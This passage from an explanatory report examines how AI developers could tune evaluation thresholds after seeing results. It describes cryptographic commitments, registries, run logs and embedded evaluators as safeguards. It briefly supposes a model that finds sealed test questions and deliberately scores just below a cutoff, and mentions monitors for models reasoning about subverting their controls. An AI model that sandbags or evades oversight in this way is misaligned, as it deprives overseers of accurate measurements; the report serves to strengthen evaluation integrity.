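| Existing classifier | 0.70 (old) | 120 (60%) | 150 (1.5%) |
| Existing classifier | 0.68 | 128 (64%) | 172 (1.7%) |
| Retrained classifier | 0.70 (old) | 142 (71%) | 80 (0.8%) |
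| Retrained classifier | 0.58 (new) | 172 (86%) | 171 (1.7%) |

The new version meets both promises. If its true detection rate were only 80%, there would be about a 2% chance of it flagging 172 or more of the 200 requests. The developer publishes all four rows and does not change the figures for earlier months. The threshold has moved a long way, from 0.70 to 0.58, but the promised rates and the method have not changed since launch.

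A much smaller change could be tuning. Suppose the retrained classifier had caught only 156 of the 200 requests, or 78%, and an engineer with access to the holdout scores noticed that a threshold of 0.56 would have caught 162, or 81%. The developer could start using 0.56 immediately, since it catches more attacks, provided the false positive rate stayed within 2%. But reporting 81% as a pass would be post hoc threshold tuning. The developer would have to report the failure at 0.58 and test 0.56 on new requests. Lowering the promised detection rate to 75% for this release would also be tuning.

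## Whether outsiders can check which came first

Before opening the holdout set, the committee that recalibrated the cyber classifier recorded which version it would test. If it had instead tried several thresholds on the holdout set before writing the record, the published table would look the same. Insiders know which happened, but customers and regulators have to take the developer's word for it.

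To confirm the order, an outsider needs to know that the plan existed by a certain date and that nobody had run the test by then. Cryptography can easily establish the first fact, but the second is much harder because it requires proving that something did not happen.

### Committing to a plan without publishing it

A commitment is a dated, tamper-evident record of a document. The author can reveal the document later so that others can check it against the record. Commitments rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used US standard, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single digit in the file gives an unrelated one.

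1. The team writes its complete evaluation plan, including the 60% cutoff, as a file.
2. It generates a secret random value of 256 bits.
3. It joins the random value and the plan and calculates the hash of the result.
4. It publishes the hash somewhere it cannot backdate, such as a registry that someone else runs.
5. It runs the test.
6. It reveals the plan and the random value. Anyone can join them, calculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

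If the team revealed a plan with a cutoff of 65% instead, the hashes would not match. To hide the switch, the team would have needed to prepare two different plans with the same hash. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

The random value keeps the plan secret until the team reveals it. A cutoff in whole percentages has only 101 possible values. Without the random value, someone who knew the rest of the plan could hash all 101 versions in less than a second and see which one matched. With 20 possible elicitation budgets and ten possible margins of error, there would be 20,200 versions, still few enough to hash easily. Including the sealed questions in the file would not stop a grader who has them, or a model that has found them and wants to score just below the cutoff, from guessing the plan this way. With the random value included,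 the guesser would also have to find the right one among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

The random value must have a fixed length. Otherwise the team could move the boundary between it and the plan. If the value ended in 6 and the plan began with "5%", the team could later claim that the plan began with "65%", and the hash would still match.

The team can also hash each part of the plan separately, with its own random value, and publish a single hash of the resulting list of hashes. It can later reveal the list and the cutoff while keeping the questions secret. An AI safety institute that receives the questions privately can confirm that their hash is on the list.

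### Two ways to cheat with a valid hash

The team could commit to two plans, one with a cutoff of 60% and one with 65%, and publish the hashes in different places. If the model scores 61%, the team reveals only the second plan, under which the score falls below the cutoff. The hash matches and the date is genuine. Further plans could cover different rules for excluding runs or grading answers. With five such plans, the team would have as much choice as if it had picked the best of five evaluations afterwards. It could also commit to one plan and never reveal it if the result was unwelcome.

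The other trick is to run the test privately before committing to a cutoff. Suppose a team runs it on Monday, sees a score of 61%, commits to a cutoff of 65% on Tuesday and runs the test again on Wednesday in front of witnesses. Every check succeeds because the plan came before Wednesday's run. Outsiders can use a hash to confirm that the plan was written by Tuesday, but not to rule out an earlier run.

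A registry that counts commitments closes the first loophole. It accepts entries only from identified developers, numbers them, and records which evaluation and training run each one concerns. It sets a date for revealing each plan and publishes a list of those not yet revealed. A second plan for the same evaluation counts as an amendment and needs a reason. Readers must also reject any hash from outside the registry, or developers could still use spare ones published elsewhere.

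The registry's own staff might delete or backdate an entry. Each entry can include the hash of the one before it to expose such changes. If someone removes entry 14, the hash stored in entry 15 no longer matches the entry before it, and anyone who saved a later hash can show that the record has changed. Web browsers already rely on public logs with similar protection to catch wrongly issued website certificates.

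Run logs make private testing harder to hide. Software can record the time, checkpoint, prompt and score whenever a model answers a test question, and the developer can send a hash of the log to the registry each day. Nobody can then delete a bad run unnoticed. The developer could still test the model on a machine that keeps no log, and the extra computing would be too small to stand out in its bills. Three runs of the biology test would produce 600 answers in total, which at perhaps 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) each is only 3 million tokens. But hiding a run would have to be deliberate, and at least one employee would know about it.

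The strongest remedy is for an outside body to write the questions and release them only after the developer has committed to its plan, so the developer cannot test its model on them beforehand. The developer will probably have seen the questions by the end of the evaluation, so the next model needs new ones.

Even without access to the official questions, a developer can write similar ones and use them to forecast the official score. If the model scores 61% on 200 of the developer's questions, its score on 200 equally difficult official questions will usually be within about ten percentage points of 61%. More practice questions would narrow the margin to about seven points but no further, because the official 200 are themselves a sample. A team that had already tested its model on the official questions could commit to a cutoff of 65% and be fairly confident that the model would score below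 it. Without them, the team might need a cutoff of 70%, which is more conspicuous and harder to justify.

### Who could hold the questions and the keys

Whoever holds the test questions needs enough expertise to write good ones, enough security to protect them and no stake in the result. Government AI safety institutes are obvious candidates, and nonprofit evaluators already do related work. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported testing of early checkpoints by outside teams, who use their own methods. Their tests of GPT-5 covered subjects including offensive cybersecurity and planning laboratory work. These tests supplement OpenAI's own evaluations, so the company could still choose its own cutoffs late.

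METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies that could deny it access for future assessments.

Security may be the harder requirement. In a February post on confidentiality, METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted, only researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Yet in an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it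 considered both incidents near misses. Someone who stole a set of biology questions might gain hazardous information as well as spoil the test.

The holder could reduce this risk by encrypting the questions and splitting the key between two other organisations. One piece is a random number and the other is the number that combines with it to produce the key, so neither piece alone reveals anything about the key. Both organisations release their pieces once the registry has recorded the developer's commitment. Other schemes allow any two of three pieces to decrypt the questions, which helps if one organisation loses its piece. Splitting the key protects the questions only in storage, because people still see them when writing them and running the test.

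### METR inside Anthropic

An evaluator who works inside a company can look for evidence of private test runs that outsiders would never see. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

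That is a stronger right to publish than METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR could describe the important redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

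The access revealed how close one result was to a threshold. Anthropic's public August report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but also said that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

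This checks how Anthropic applied the threshold, but not when it chose the wording. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July, the same month as those models, so the dates of its drafts and first estimates would help show which came first. Someone with employee-like access might be able to compare those dates. But the arrangement does not appear to require Anthropic to give METR its cutoffs before testing, so METR would have to reconstruct the order from Anthropic's records.

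METR makes changes to its own work easier to check. It published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, along with a list of the differences.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers study the internal workings of models. The terms are clearest in the agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce, which both evaluate AI models for dangerous behaviour.

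| Terms | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
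| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to explain limits | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions | May disclose restrictions that meaningfully affected its conclusions, and requests for access that OpenAI declined |

None of the terms listed in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* requires OpenAI to fix its thresholds before testing or to disclose when it chose them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) names four subjects in advance, including whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. This limits how far Apollo and OpenAI can change the subjects later, but it leaves the pass mark open, since "detectable" could mean detectable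 60% of the time or 99%.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further restriction that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This matters for post hoc threshold tuning because an employee's memory may be the only evidence that a colleague proposed a new cutoff after seeing the score.

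Access to internal messages would help too, because dated messages about a disputed cutoff would probably be better evidence than an interview months later. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

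OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its pilot does not provide it. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise.

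The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also hide some threshold decisions. If OpenAI decided that an unreleased model was below a capability threshold and used it widely among its own staff, Transluce could report any concern to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its unredacted findings, but it could not publish the result. Transluce can still put pressure on OpenAI by asking for dated drafts of a cutoff and later telling the public if OpenAI refused.

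Embedded assessors would learn most if they arrived before the final test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose long before the final checkpoint, so testing only that checkpoint could not have caught it. An assessor present throughout training can also see which scores the developer already had when it wrote its rule. METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to this level of access, because it will cover checkpoints and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

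Another option is to assess models at fixed times, which gives developers less room to postpone a test until a convenient checkpoint is ready. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a window from 16 February to 16 March.

### Publishing a change and being forbidden to make one

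California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that ignores a threshold it has published can therefore break the law. But the developer chooses the threshold, and the law does not clearly require the framework to cover the cutoff for each evaluation test.

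The developer may also change its framework, but if it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The notice may come after the model's release. Suppose the biology team's 60% cutoff appeared in the framework. The developer could raise it to 65% on 1 March, release the model, which scored 61%, on 3 March, and explain the change on 31 March. If the cutoff appeared only in an internal document, the developer might not have to announce the change at all. Anthropic's own policy is stricter about timing and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

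SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that falsely claimed to have set its cutoff before testing could violate this rule. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could check it later.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. When signatories define risk tiers, the tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not reached, so the code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring developers to set a threshold in advance.

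Signatories may still revise the tiers. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it, so the office learns of a change sooner than SB 53 requires developers to tell the public. But signatories do not need the office's approval first, and the Code does not require them to judge a model by the tiers in force when testing began.

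The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, focuses on outside scrutiny. Anthropic's October announcement describes a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A promise to hire an auditor does not specify when the company must choose its thresholds, but the forthcoming standards could. For instance, they could require companies to register each cutoff before the first run and, if a cutoff changes after a model has been tested, to judge that model by both the old cutoff and the new one.

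### Secrecy, hazardous information and speed

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. The British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

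The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a case for withholding information from the public "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The same reasoning applies to evaluation plans, since an auditor can check dates and documents without publishing them.

The secrecy objection is also weaker for thresholds than for the evidence Anthropic withheld. Details of how a company speeds up its research could help a rival, but a cutoff of 60% and the date someone chose it would help very little. A registry entry might reveal that a new model was nearly ready, so the registry could use a code name and publish the details after release. A hash of the plan with a proper random value discloses nothing else about it.

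A developer can commit to its hazardous biology questions without publishing them, but someone outside has to read them to confirm that they match the plan and test the right abilities. Every additional reader and computer system adds some risk, as METR's near misses illustrate. A government institute with cleared staff is probably better placed than a small nonprofit to hold the most dangerous material, although outsiders then have to trust the institute's account. A wider range of organisations can hold less hazardous tests, such as the cyber classifier's holdout set.

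The objection about speed depends on which safeguard a developer adopts. Unlike Anthropic's board under the company's early policy, a registry would not have to approve each new test. Calculating a hash takes less than a second, so a team can invent a test, register its cutoff, and then run it, all on the same day. OpenAI could have registered a cutoff this way for the replacement exploit test it built for Astra.

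Having an outside organisation hold the test questions is slower, because it has to write, protect and perhaps grade them. Preparing a biology test may take weeks, so the organisation has to start well before the model is ready. An urgent change to a monitor's flag threshold cannot wait that long. The developer can make it at once, register the old and new values with the reason, and let an auditor check the decision afterwards using seeded requests and the run logs.
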